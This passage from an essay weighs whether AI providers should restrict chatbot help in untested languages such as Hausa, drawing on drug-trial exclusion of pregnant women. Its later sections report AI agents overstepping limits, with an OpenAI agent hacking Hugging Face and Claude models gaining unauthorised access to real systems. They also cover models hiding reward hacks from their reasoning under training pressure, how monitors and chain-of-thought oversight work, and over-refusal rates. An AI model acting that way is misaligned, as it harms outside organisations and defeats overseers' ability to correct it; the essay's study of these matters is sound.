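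The FDA reversed the policy in 1993. Its new guideline emphasised contraception and pregnancy tests where appropriate, and informed consent, which meant telling women what researchers did and did not know about a drug. But Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Plans to Get Tough On Clinical Trials That Don’t Include Women* reports that about a quarter of some 4,000 later trials still excluded women of childbearing age solely because they might become pregnant. In 2000 the FDA gave itself the power to halt certain trials that did this, according to BioCentury's *New FDA rule on clinical trial subjects* (2000).

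Pregnant women remain largely excluded from clinical trials. Fewer than 1 percent of UK trials include them, according to the British medicines regulator, MHRA (2026). Yet *Points to Consider on the Use of Medicines in Pregnancy* reports that more than 80 percent of pregnant patients receive treatments that have not been adequately studied in pregnancy. Of 172 medicines that the FDA approved between 2000 and 2010, 98 percent lacked clear information about the risk of birth defects, according to *Experiences and Perspectives of Marketing Authorisation Holders towards Medication Safety Monitoring*. Medicines with an undetermined risk take an average of 27 years to receive a more precise rating.

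The exclusion therefore moved much of the risk out of trials, where researchers watch closely for harm, and into ordinary care. A draft international guideline, FDA's *E21 Inclusion of Pregnant and Breastfeeding Women in Clinical Trials*, lists the consequences of the missing data: women stop treatments they need, take ones that harm them or their children, or get the wrong dose. It recommends considering pregnant women for trials of every product that women of childbearing age are expected to use. The final version is not due until early 2028, according to *EMA Publishes Comments on ICH E21*.

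Fear of lawsuits is one reason the exclusion of pregnant women from clinical research has lasted. But the National Academies' *Advancing Clinical Research with Pregnant and Lactating Populations* (2024) found limited evidence of liability for including them, and concluded that leaving them out appears to increase the potential for harm.

A provider that has no Hausa reviewers is also leaving a group out of its tests. If it offers full service in Hausa anyway, its users are like a pregnant woman taking a drug that hasn't been studied in pregnancy. If it refuses to answer in Hausa, some of them will get an equivalent service from another company. The comparison is imperfect because women could still get a drug once it was on sale, whereas a language restriction withholds the product itself. But in both cases, a temporary precaution can outlast its reasons if nobody is required to gather the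 evidence needed to lift it.

### From one diagnosis to a general assistant

Vandersluis and Savulescu's definition of selective deployment covers groups for whom a tool might perform "unpredictably", but they justify leaving a group out because including its members would harm them. For an unverified language, the provider doesn't know whether including its speakers would harm them. The argument therefore applies much better to a language in which tests have found too many harmful answers than to one that nobody has tested.

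The excluded patients in their examples can also get care elsewhere. Men with breast cancer can still see an oncologist, and a dermatologist can examine a mole on any skin. The mother in northern Nigeria may have no nurse within reach. Withholding the model leaves her no worse off than before it existed, but that would be true of anyone denied it. The provider still has to ask whether a cautious answer would be better for her than none.

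A breast cancer tool has one use, so a developer can decide once whether it suits men. A general assistant has many uses, such as writing letters, explaining homework, drafting contracts and discussing fevers, and the conditions for leaving a group out may hold for one but not another. Doubts about the assistant's advice on drug doses in Hausa, for example, don't justify refusing to write letters in Hausa. The provider should therefore check the conditions for each kind of request.

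The test also assumes that the group left out is the one at risk. Refusing weapons requests in Hausa mainly protects people who don't speak Hausa, so the provider has to justify the restriction by the safety of those people, not as a favour to Hausa speakers.

Finally, a developer can exclude a group only if it can identify the group's members. When it can't, Vandersluis and Savulescu favour delaying the tool for everyone. Delaying a chatbot would deny it to hundreds of millions of people because language identification software makes errors, so a milder restriction would be better.

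### When a warning is enough

An app's developer can tell a man with melanoma whether the app has enough examples of skin like his, which he can't find out himself. Vandersluis and Savulescu accept that informing users this way could be an alternative to excluding them, provided the tool is accurate enough to be useful and the developer can measure its accuracy for their group. A chatbot provider could likewise tell Hausa speakers what it knows about the chatbot's safety in their language and let them decide whether to use it.

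Withholding help from adults for their own good is paternalism. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill considered a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge might hold, Mill thought the bystander should warn him and let him choose. When a model's safety in a language can't be checked, harm is also uncertain, so the case for warning users and letting them choose is stronger than it would be if the model were known to fail.

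A provider that refuses to answer isn't coercing anyone, just as a pharmacist who declines to sell a medicine isn't, and nobody has a general right to a company's advice. But the provider gives the same advice to English speakers, and it has decided on behalf of Hausa speakers that no answer is better than an unchecked one. Some Hausa speakers have no doctor and might reasonably disagree.

People give informed consent to unmeasured risks when they join early drug trials, and under the FDA's 1993 guideline, researchers should explain what they don't know. A developer can likewise post a notice in Hausa that nobody has tested the model's medical advice. But researchers in a trial watch for side effects and can stop the treatment, whereas a mother asking the model about her feverish child may be alone. Mill made exceptions to his liberty principle for children and for people too agitated to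 think clearly. The child can't consent, although parents normally make such decisions.

*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) compares withholding an uncertain prediction from a human decision-maker with showing it under a yellow flag that warns of the uncertainty. It finds the flag easier to justify under British equality law, because the person affected goes through the same process as everyone else, with extra information. Withholding the prediction is justified only if people decide better without it, and the evidence for this is mixed. But a flag could also make outcomes worse for some groups, so somebody has to check its effects each time.

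For a chatbot, a warning is enough when

- the harm would fall on the user, or on someone the user may properly decide for;
- there is no good evidence that the answers are worse than the help the user would otherwise get;
- the warning tells the user something they can act on, such as which symptoms need a hospital;
- the user can notice a mistake, or recover from it, before it does serious damage.

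Most requests for help with letters, schoolwork or recipes meet all four conditions, and many hardly need a warning. A request for a small child's drug dose usually fails the last one. The provider can justify temporarily withholding the model's own answer in that case, especially if it offers a prepared answer instead. A request for help with a weapon fails the first condition, and the user's consent is irrelevant.

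### The standing of a language

So far the argument has treated language as a way of getting information, but philosophers who write about linguistic justice point out that it is also part of how people are respected. In *Linguistic Justice for Europe and for the World* (2011), Philippe Van Parijs discusses three kinds of unfairness between speakers of different languages. Some people have to learn a common language, while its native speakers benefit without that effort. People who speak it badly have fewer opportunities. And when one language has a higher status than another, its speakers may seem to have a higher status too.

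A chatbot that tells Hausa speakers to use English can harm them in three ways. They have to translate, they get worse help if their English is poor, and they learn that the chatbot can speak their language but has been set not to. Unlike skin colour, language is something a person can change, but someone who needs help treating a fever can't learn English in time. If children find that a chatbot helps with homework only in English, they have one more reason to stop using Hausa for serious subjects.

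These are good reasons for a provider to invest in Hausa, but they don't show that it should offer every answer before testing. A provider whose chatbot recommends a dangerous dose in fluent Hausa isn't treating Hausa speakers as equals either. *Medical artificial intelligence and the right to health* argues that a system which speeds up consultations for people without an accent or dialect, while disadvantaging others, doesn't straightforwardly advance the right to health, even if average results improve. That criticism applies whether a chatbot gives Hausa speakers bad answers or none.

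Equal respect is better understood as requiring equal effort. A provider shows equal respect by applying the same safety standard in Hausa as in English, paying Hausa speakers to help set and check that standard, and explaining any restriction in Hausa. It should also ask Hausa speakers which risks they would accept, since they may value a cautious answer about a fever more or less than the company expects. A panel of Hausa-speaking parents and nurses could help decide how low the failure rate has to be, though it could not measure that rate.

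## Ending a restriction

A restriction removes much of the usual pressure on a provider to fix the problem. If its model won't give drug doses in Hausa, the provider has no real answers to check and gets no complaints about bad ones. Hausa speakers who need this help go elsewhere, so they bring in less revenue and the provider has less reason to hire reviewers for them. Peppin and colleagues describe a similar cycle in AI development generally. Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote and use models to evaluate output, and both practices work best in languages where models are already good.

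The provider can keep some of this evidence if it plans ahead. It can count the questions it turns away to see how many people want the help. With users' permission, it can also have the model draft the withheld answers and pay Hausa-speaking nurses to grade them, without showing the drafts to users.

### An exit plan for one language and topic

In an exit plan, the provider commits to conditions for ending the restriction, names who is responsible for meeting them, and says what will happen if they aren't met. A provider that restricted its model's answers in Hausa about children's drug doses could publish the following plan on the day the restriction began. The figures are invented.

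| Part of the plan | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Scope | The model gives no doses of malaria or fever medicine for children in Hausa. Users get a prepared answer that lists danger signs and tells them where to find help. |
| Failure rate to show | Below 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence |
| Test | 1,000 new questions in the words that parents and nurses use, with no more than four harmful answers. At least 85 percent of the answers must also be useful. |
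| Reviewers | Two Hausa-speaking clinicians grade each answer separately, and a third settles disagreements. |
| Owner | One named manager, who controls the budget for the test |
| Deadline | First test within three months, decision within six |
| Publication | Every result, including failures, in Hausa and English within two weeks |
| Appeal | Any user or clinic can ask an outside panel to narrow or lift the restriction, and the panel replies within 30 days. |
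| Missed deadline | An outside health organisation runs the test with money that the provider deposited at the start, and the provider must act on the result. |

The limit is stricter than the 2.4 percent in the earlier example because a wrong dose can kill a small child. The requirement for useful answers stops the provider from passing the test with a model that refuses everything.

A model with a true failure rate of 0.2 percent would pass about 95 percent of the time. At 0.5 percent, which is also good enough, it would pass only 44 percent of the time. A provider that expects a rate near 0.5 percent should have reviewers grade 3,000 answers and allow up to 20 harmful ones, which raises the chance of passing to about 92 percent.

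The provider has to publish its failures because repeated testing makes a lucky pass more likely. A model exactly at the 1 percent limit has about a 3 percent chance of passing a single test. If the provider quietly tests it ten times, with new questions each time, the chance of at least one pass is about 25 percent.

The deposit gives the provider a reason to test the model by the deadline. Without it, the provider would lose nothing by waiting while the restriction continued. If a missed deadline ended the restriction automatically, parents would get doses that nobody had checked. If the model fails the test, the provider should announce a repair and a new date. After a second failure, the outside panel could consider whether a narrower restriction would be enough, such as one covering only infants.

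The deposit need not be large. If writing and checking a question takes five minutes and each of the two reviewers needs two minutes per answer, the test takes 150 hours of work, or $6,000 at $40 an hour. The provider would have to repeat the grading for each major new version, at about $2,700 each time, and would occasionally need new questions. The Frontier Model Forum recommends protected test sets and regular updates because test questions can leak into training data.

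A restriction on weapons requests needs a different condition for ending. The provider could lift it once its filters catch about the same share of dangerous requests in Hausa as in English. The provider should publish the overall result but keep the test prompts private.

### Training a model to refuse in more languages

If the model fails the test, the provider has to improve it, for example by having people write training examples. In 2024, Cohere's Aya project released a set of harmful prompts written by people, which researchers still use as a test. But projects that rely on volunteers are fragile. According to Peppin and colleagues, 35 volunteers made a strong start on Burmese in another part of the Aya project, then stopped contributing when civil war broke out in Myanmar.

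Neuwinger and colleagues instead used software to produce examples, swapping details in prompts as they did for their over-refusal test in 60 languages. They turned 2,500 harmful English prompts into templates and filled these with dangerous or harmless details to make about 1.8 million training prompts in 44 languages. They first trained the model on refusals of the harmful prompts and useful answers to the harmless ones, then on comparisons between its own better and worse answers.

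The table shows results for four small open models before and after both steps. The first two measures are average percentages across the test languages, and the last is a score out of 100.

| Model | Complied with harmful prompts | Refused harmless prompts | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3 → 1.4 | 10.3 → 6.3 | 63.3 → 51.4 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.3 → 1.3 | 23.2 → 6.0 | 80.2 → 72.4 |
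| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5 → 2.9 | 2.7 → 19.8 | 83.0 → 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9 → 2.0 | 4.5 → 5.3 | 84.0 → 68.5 |

Both Apertus models became safer and refused fewer harmless requests. For Olmo, the training may have done more harm than good. If one request in 100 is malicious and a harmful answer does 40 times as much harm as a useful answer does good, the training prevents harm equal to the benefit of about 7 useful answers per 100 requests. Over the same 100 requests, it loses about 17 useful answers because Olmo refuses more harmless requests. The true loss is probably smaller, because the harmless prompts used to measure it were written to resemble harmful ones.

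The drop in mathematics matters for the mother's question because working out a dose from a child's weight requires school arithmetic. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect that the general training examples they mixed in partly caused the drop, so better examples might prevent it. They also found that safety improved almost as much in languages missing from the training set. However, automated judges graded the answers, and the tests used single messages instead of conversations.

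### Models that recognise harm but don't refuse

A provider could repair a model with less work if the model already detected harmful requests in the weaker language. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested this in 23 languages on three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models refused 87.9 percent of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages, but only 43.9 percent in Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

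To see whether the models had recognised the harm, they measured how harmful requests shift the models' internal states, as Oppong and colleagues did, but across all ten high-resource languages. The average shift gave them a direction, *v*. They then scored each request *x* by how far the model's internal state, *h*(*x*), pointed that way:

$$s(x) = h(x) \cdot v$$

In most of the languages, a harmful request scored higher than a harmless one more than 85 percent of the time. But both kinds tended to score lower in the weaker languages, so harmful requests often fell below the level at which the model refuses.

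This result can be true even though Oppong and colleagues found that very little of the English refusal signal carries over to languages such as Hausa. They measured the size of the signal, while Aziz and colleagues measured whether it still separates harmful requests from harmless ones. A weak signal can do that if it is consistent. The studies also used different languages and calculated the direction differently.

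Aziz and colleagues then used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each weak language to adjust the level at which a request counts as harmful. For requests above that level, software strengthened the signal inside the model. The average refusal rate rose from 43.9 to 67.2 percent for harmful requests and from 9.8 to 12.7 percent for harmless ones.

Individual results varied widely around the averages. In Yoruba, Google's Gemma 2 went from refusing 66.6 percent of harmful requests to refusing 90.4 percent, and it also refused fewer harmless ones. In Amharic, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 improved only from 4.4 to 32.2 percent. In nearly all of Gemma's remaining failures, the software had misclassified the request as harmless, which better examples might fix. In about two-thirds of Qwen's, the software had classified the request correctly but the model still didn't refuse. So a provider should find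 out which step is failing before choosing a repair.

A translator can collect 64 examples in about a day, so this method is a good one to try first. It requires access to the model's internals, which the provider has but a clinic using the model usually doesn't. Nobody has shown that the method works on the largest models.

Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, also tried to extend models' safety in English to other languages. In three small open models, they found connections that are active when the model refuses harmful requests, some of which English shares with other languages. They then trained only the connections active in English refusals, less than 1 percent of each model, on harmful requests and refusals in English and in translation.

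On one test of Llama 3.1, the share of harmful prompts that got harmful answers fell from 40.1 to 2.1 percent in Bengali and from 48.6 to 1.4 percent in Swahili. On MultiJail, a harder test for the trained model, it fell from 49.5 to 10.8 percent in Bengali and from 37.8 to 5.7 percent in Swahili. In Qwen3, the average rate on MultiJail was 8.3 percent when the team trained the chosen connections, compared with 26.9 percent when it trained an equally large random set.

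The method can help languages without training examples. The team left each of five languages out of training in turn and tested Gemma 2 in that language. The average rate on MultiJail still fell from 10.1 to 3.9 percent, though Bengali improved less, from 13.0 to 7.3 percent.

The effect on over-refusal was mixed. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, refusals fell from 0.8 to 0.4 percent for Gemma and from 6.4 to 4.0 percent for Llama, but rose from 1.6 to 5.6 percent for Qwen3. XSTest was originally an English test, so Miao and colleagues' evidence on weaker languages is better for harmful requests than for over-refusal. An automated judge decided which answers were harmful.

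All of this work teaches models when to refuse. It could help a provider lift a restriction on weapons requests, but it won't teach a model the right dose of a malaria drug. For that, the provider needs accurate medical examples in Hausa.

### Coverage tiers

The Frontier Model Forum suggests sorting languages into three tiers, because there are more than 7,000 languages and no testing programme can cover them all in depth. The first tier would get full capability and the second basic capability. The third, for low-resource languages, would get a minimum level of safety and some research funding. The Forum would choose the first tier by factors such as the number of speakers, the presence of dangerous groups, and available resources.

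The proposal concerns tests for weapons and cyberattack risks, not chatbot service in general, and the Forum doesn't define the floor. The Forum wants tests of attempts to get around safeguards to cover more languages, since attackers can use any language.

If a provider used such tiers to decide what to offer, a language could end up in the lowest tier because companies had neglected it, and then get less testing because of its tier. The lowest tier also shouldn't have a higher permitted failure rate for the same request, because a wrong dose does just as much damage to a child whose parents speak a language with few speakers. Tiers that differ in how many topics the provider has tested are easier to defend.

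Speakers in the lowest tier would then get help with fewer risky subjects, but the help would meet the same standard. The provider also owes them emergency information that a fluent speaker has checked, an explanation in their own language of what is missing, and a way to report a bad answer to someone who can read it. It should publish the conditions for moving a language to a higher tier. For example, the provider could be required to start testing if a local university offers qualified reviewers.

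### The New Delhi commitments

On 19 February 2026, at a summit in India, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Four Indian developers, Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI, also signed, according to TelecomLive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*. One of the two commitments is about sharing data on how people use AI. Under the other, companies and governments will work together on "datasets, benchmarks, and expertise" for testing in under-represented languages, as Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* reports.

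The commitments are voluntary, as Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) notes. An outsider can check whether a dataset exists, but a promise to work together doesn't specify which languages a company will test, how many harmful answers are too many, or when the results are due.

In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) welcome the commitments as a big step but worry that they could become a box-checking exercise. They want independent evaluators, regular publication of detailed results, and reports back to the communities that took part. They also point out that companies that give researchers special access are choosing their own evaluators.

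No public progress report seems to have appeared since February. That does not yet break a promise, but supporters of a similar voluntary agreement, the Hamburg Declaration on responsible AI, have shown that reporting within a year is possible. According to BMZ Digital.Global's *Artificial Intelligence for the SDGs* (2026), the results they published after one year included open-source models for 61 African languages. The supporters reported these figures themselves, and the figures don't measure how safe the models are.

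In September, 60 organisations committed to a separate goal of enabling an estimated 3.4 billion speakers of under-represented languages to use AI in their own language within five years (Gibson 2026, *Five-year goal to help 3bn people use AI in their own language*). They also promised benchmarks to measure progress. Their joint statement, *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language* (Gates Foundation), adds that model makers should use these benchmarks.

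*Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* (Pollard, 2026) lists Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation among the coalition's partners. A secretariat will track what each partner has promised, though the coalition was still working out its governance. A provider could use the secretariat to register its plans for ending a restriction, which would give outsiders a date and a failure rate to check.

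### Languages too small for the test

Some languages will never have two clinicians available to grade a thousand answers. Models can hardly speak the smallest languages, so the problem mostly concerns those with perhaps a few thousand to a few hundred thousand speakers.

Retesting is a bigger obstacle than the first test. In a language with 2,000 speakers, the hypothetical $6,000 test would cost $3 per speaker. If the provider released three new versions a year and retested ten topics each time, grading would cost about $80,000 a year, or $40 per speaker. It would also take 2,000 hours a year, more than a full-time job, from people the community needs as nurses.

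A permanent restriction avoids this work, and may do little harm to people who also speak a larger language that the provider has tested. But older people and small children often don't speak one. The provider should still review the restriction every year or two, because models and testing will improve.

A provider could also end a restriction on weaker evidence if it told users how limited that evidence was. One nurse could grade 100 answers in a little over three hours. If the nurse found none dangerous, the provider could report that result and add that up to 3 in 100 answers might still be dangerous. Like a warning, this would be enough for general health information, but not for a child's drug dose or a weapons request.

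The community could also run the tests itself. Local people know which questions matter and how their neighbours would ask them. Bhatia and colleagues describe Samiksha, a set of tests that Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project developed with community health workers in India. The workers explained which terms people use and how long they like answers to be. Such details can be crucial. Pollard repeats a Gates Foundation warning that when a pregnant Malawian woman says her waters have broken, a model could translate her words as "thrown away water".

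In community testing, a small group of reviewers may overlook harm to a minority in their community, and they may lack medical training. A provider could also use volunteers to avoid paying for its own safety work. The provider should pay the reviewers, bring in outside clinicians with an interpreter where necessary, and remain responsible for the model's answers. The community should decide who may use its questions and recordings.

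For most topics in these languages, a small community-run test with disclosure is better than a permanent restriction. The provider should keep restrictions for the few topics where a mistake could kill someone or where the danger is to outsiders.

### Who should pay

A provider should pay for the tests needed to end its restriction, because it chose which languages to test and it profits from the model. But if only providers that restrict a language had to pay, the cheapest choice would be to offer full service without testing. Every provider with a substantial number of users in a language should therefore have to pay for testing, whether or not it restricts its model's help in that language.

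Some costs make more sense to share. If one company pays for a good set of Hausa medical questions, its rivals can use it for free, so each company has a reason to wait for another to pay. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, points out that organisations usually collect language data for their own use and rarely check it well enough for others to rely on, an approach it considers costly and unsustainable. A public body could store shared test questions securely and keep a list of qualified reviewers, while each provider paid to have its own model graded. The Frontier Model Forum thinks government AI safety institutes are well placed to bring together experts who are native speakers and to store sensitive tests.

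Governments and donors have started to contribute. In July 2026, Benin, Kenya, Namibia, Nigeria and Togo backed ATLAS Umoja AI, a project to pool expertise and data for African languages, according to tech.africa's *Five African governments back African-language AI push* (2026). A group that includes the Gates Foundation and German, British and Canadian donors has committed $10 million to getting African languages into models' training, according to Devex's *Donors commit $10M to include African languages in AI models*. At the invented price above, the same sum would pay for about 1,700 tests, each of one topic in one language.

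Donors could pay for work that rich companies should do themselves. They can reduce this risk by funding shared questions, reviewers' training and the smallest languages, and by requiring companies that use the results to publish their failure rates. The smallest languages need steady funding, since a single grant might pay for testing one version of a model but not the next. Peppin and colleagues recommend long-term funding for people who write and label data in endangered languages.

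## The same choice in other uses that are hard to check

The choice about Hausa is one version of a wider question. Should an AI system do less wherever people can't tell whether it is behaving well? Always answering yes would stop almost everything, because no amount of sampling can rule out catastrophic harm even in English. Always answering no would ignore what happened on Facebook in Myanmar. The size of the possible harm matters everywhere, and four further questions help to decide how far the reasoning about languages carries over:

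- Does an identifiable disadvantaged group pay for the limit? Hausa speakers do, so the provider owes them a justification and should look for something less burdensome.
- Can money and effort close the gap? In Hausa they can, which is why a restriction there should have a deadline. A deadline makes less sense where nobody knows how to do the checking.
- Can misuse move into the unchecked area from elsewhere? In Hausa it can, through translation software.
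- Do users have a good alternative? The mother in northern Nigeria may have only a worse chatbot. Where people can easily get the same help in another way, a limit costs little, and weaker evidence can justify it.

### Speech and images

A voice carries information that a transcript leaves out, such as signs of the speaker's age. If someone asks how to light a gas stove, the transcript is the same for a five-year-old and an adult, but the two should get different answers.

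*VoxSafeBench* (2026) tested speech models on 22 kinds of task in two languages, with matching text and audio. The models refused harmful requests about as often in speech as in text. But they often protected secrets such as account numbers less well in speech, and they often answered as usual when the risk lay in who was speaking or in the surroundings. The strongest models could usually identify the sound that signalled the risk when asked about it, and they responded well when it was described in words. They failed to act on it when they only heard it. Aziz and colleagues found a similar pattern in weaker languages, where models often recognised harm but didn't refuse.

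Other tests show that the safety gap between text and speech depends on the model. *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025) reports that Qwen2-Audio did not refuse about 1 percent of harmful requests in text and 5 percent in speech. For Typhoon-audio, the figures were 56 and 80 percent. Some of those answers may have been harmless. In *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026), the answers from Microsoft's Phi-4 were slightly more toxic with speech, while those from Qwen2 were slightly more toxic with text. There is less public evidence on images. The section on safety with images in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is about one page long.

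A provider that can't check its model's speech could withhold voice mode, or have it decline topics that the model handles in writing. No company seems to have said publicly that it did either for that reason. Google gave no reason for leaving out images of people in some languages.

Most users would lose little if voice mode were withheld, because they can type. But someone who is blind or never learned to read may have no other way to use the model. If the mother in northern Nigeria can't read Hausa, withholding voice has the same effect on her as withholding the language. Withholding image input would hurt her too, since a photograph of the packet is the easiest way to show the model how strong the tablets are.

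The easy remedy is to transcribe speech and apply the text filters, but a transcript leaves out sounds that can change the meaning. The filters therefore block some harmless requests and miss some harmful ones. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tests models on speech that seems harmful without its background sounds, such as those of an emergency team at work. A filter applied only to the words might block help for the rescuers.

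Before lifting a limit on speech, a provider would need to put matched questions to the model in text and audio and compare the results for each kind of harm, because a model can do well on average and still be weak on one kind. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), which covers assistants that see and hear from the user's point of view, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gave relatively few unsafe answers to spoken requests overall but was disproportionately weak on psychological harm. Most of the models did worse on privacy and psychological harm than on physical and financial harm. A provider could therefore open its voice mode for recipes and repairs before conversations about self-harm. The testing is straightforward, though recordings and reviewers cost money.

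### Expert biology and cybersecurity

Few people can tell whether a laboratory procedure would work, and some of those who can would rather the model didn't explain it to strangers. Besides limiting Fable 5's help with cybersecurity, Anthropic has strict filters for biology. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a public reply to a critic in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists these filters among the safety measures that were very costly to the company. He justifies the filters by saying that trials of how much the models help people with dangerous biology had produced worrying results, and that Anthropic had seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons.

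Amodei was defending his company's record, so he had reason to stress the cost. Still, he cites test results that led Anthropic to limit its models' help with biology, whereas a provider restricts help in Hausa because it doesn't know how the model behaves in that language.

Limits on help with biology and security mostly hurt biologists, security workers and students. There seems to be no public estimate of how much research the biology filters have delayed. Many of these people have colleagues and textbooks to turn to, and institutions that can vouch for them, although a biologist at a small university in a poor country may find it harder to get approval.

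Paying for more testing closes only part of this gap. A company can hire experts to grade answers, but confirming that a procedure for making a pathogen is correct gives the company a reason to withhold it, whereas a correct answer is the goal for medical questions in Hausa. Better testing can therefore lift the limit only on harmless requests that the filters block by mistake. For other requests, a provider can check who is asking, as the access programmes do, or wait until the answer is less dangerous. This can happen quickly in cybersecurity, where a flaw stops being useful to attackers once everyone has installed the fix, but there is no equivalent for a pathogen.

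Attackers already want the dangerous knowledge in this area, so they don't need to switch to it from another. But they can switch from a well-guarded model to a poorly guarded one. A company's limit therefore protects the public only to the extent that no equally capable model is easier to exploit.

The shortage of qualified reviewers also makes it harder to notice when a safeguard has stopped working. A developer can have a filter, in English or in Hausa, without knowing whether it works. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal blog, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its chemical and biological filters, which it had not noticed earlier.

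### Long tasks done by agents

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as writing a program, running it and correcting the errors. Checking the work can take longer than doing it. If an agent writes 5,000 lines of code in an hour and a careful engineer can review 400 lines an hour (both figures are invented), the review takes twelve and a half hours. A company that insisted on reading everything would lose most of the benefit of using the agent.

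Developers have recently limited their own work. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent under test hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), OpenAI said on 18 August that it would slow its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, and it delayed a release for a safety review. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that Anthropic has also reported slowing reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

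Anthropic had four incidents of its own to investigate. In each, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to another organisation's real systems during a test of its hacking ability. The model had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how hard the incidents were to find:

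1. Anthropic first used an AI-run search on roughly 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did. It found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access.
2. Staff came across the missing set in August while preparing material for outside evaluators, and found the fourth incident in it.
3. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. The scan flagged 9.2 million.
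4. Claude reviewed those 9.2 million. It found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

Reading 9.2 million transcripts at two minutes each would take about 150 people a year. Anthropic had little choice but to use a model, so the result depends on how much that model misses, as it would with an automated judge in Hausa. The model found all four known incidents, which is encouraging but weak evidence that it misses little. A reviewer that caught half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6 percent of the time, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like.

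Slower development and closer review mainly burden the developer and its paying customers. The customers can usually give an agent smaller tasks, or have people do the work as they did a year or two ago. People who misuse ordinary chatbots can switch to agents, because the same models often power both.

Paying for review helps less with agents' work than with answers in Hausa. A thousand graded answers about fever can support a decision about millions of similar questions, but agents' tasks are long and differ from one another, so the cost of review grows with the amount of work. A developer could reasonably lift limits first on tasks whose results are easy to check even if the work is long, such as writing a mathematical proof that a computer program can verify. For other tasks, it would need to know how often its automated reviewer misses a serious problem. It could measure this by testing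 the reviewer on a large set of transcripts that people had already examined, including many with known problems.

### Reasoning that people can no longer read

Developers often rely on another kind of record, the chain of thought, to supervise agents. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that a model can do only so much thinking in a single step, so to solve a hard problem it writes down an intermediate result and reads it back in for the next step. People can read these notes too. They are not a complete account of what happens inside the model, but OpenAI has caught a model misbehaving in training by monitoring them.

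Plain language is an inefficient way for a model to reason. With a technique called recurrent depth, a model passes its work through some of the same layers several times before it writes anything, so it can do more reasoning without writing it out. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, reports that this can save a lot of computing power, when many businesses are complaining about the price of the best models. The drawback is that part of the reasoning never appears in words.

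In September 2026 news broke that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its Astra model. OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said that the depth of Astra's computation, meaning how much it can do before writing something down, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. If so, Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning, and OpenAI has given up some efficiency to keep it that way. Some critics wanted OpenAI to give up all of the technique's efficiency gains. Several of them told Kahn that they worried less about Astra than about other companies following OpenAI and going further.

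The Hugging Face attack is the best argument for keeping reasoning readable. According to Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could work out afterwards what had happened. But Hashim notes that many people think better monitoring could have stopped the attack much sooner, which suggests that readable reasoning prevents harm only if it is monitored at the time.

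Developers can lose this record through training as well as through a change of design. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a result from Google's safety documentation for Gemini 4 Argon. In a small experimental run, the training process had access to the model's reasoning and so put pressure on it. The share of the model's reward hacks (ways of earning the reward without properly doing the task) that went unmentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. This was only one small run, but it supports a second limit, that developers should avoid rewarding or punishing what a model writes in its notes.

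These limits slow developers' progress and raise prices for customers, but they don't burden any disadvantaged group in particular. Customers also have a good alternative, since a model with readable reasoning can do much the same work at a higher cost. Misuse shifting to other models is a minor issue because the main worry is what the model itself does. The difficulty is that a company that keeps its model's reasoning readable may lose business to a competitor that doesn't.

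Nobody knows exactly what would justify lifting the limit. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper Pachocki co-wrote (Constantin 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*), leaves open how much monitorability is enough for safety. There is no threshold comparable to a failure rate of 1 percent. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring whether a person can follow the reasoning and whether it contains every step needed to reach the answer. A model could do well on both measures even if its written reasoning differs from the process that produced its answer.

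*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) goes further and sets out five conditions, all necessary for monitoring to work. One is that the model needs written reasoning to solve complex problems. Developers would publish an indicator for each condition, so that outsiders could see where monitoring first broke down. They could choose how to measure each one, which lets methods improve but may make companies' figures hard to compare. OpenAI already devotes about 28 pages of Astra's system card to monitorability, including an outside evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. Figures like these can show that a limit is working. Lifting the limit would require another way to see what a model is doing that works at least as well, and funding alone can't guarantee that anyone will find one.

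### When safety depends on what a model can't do

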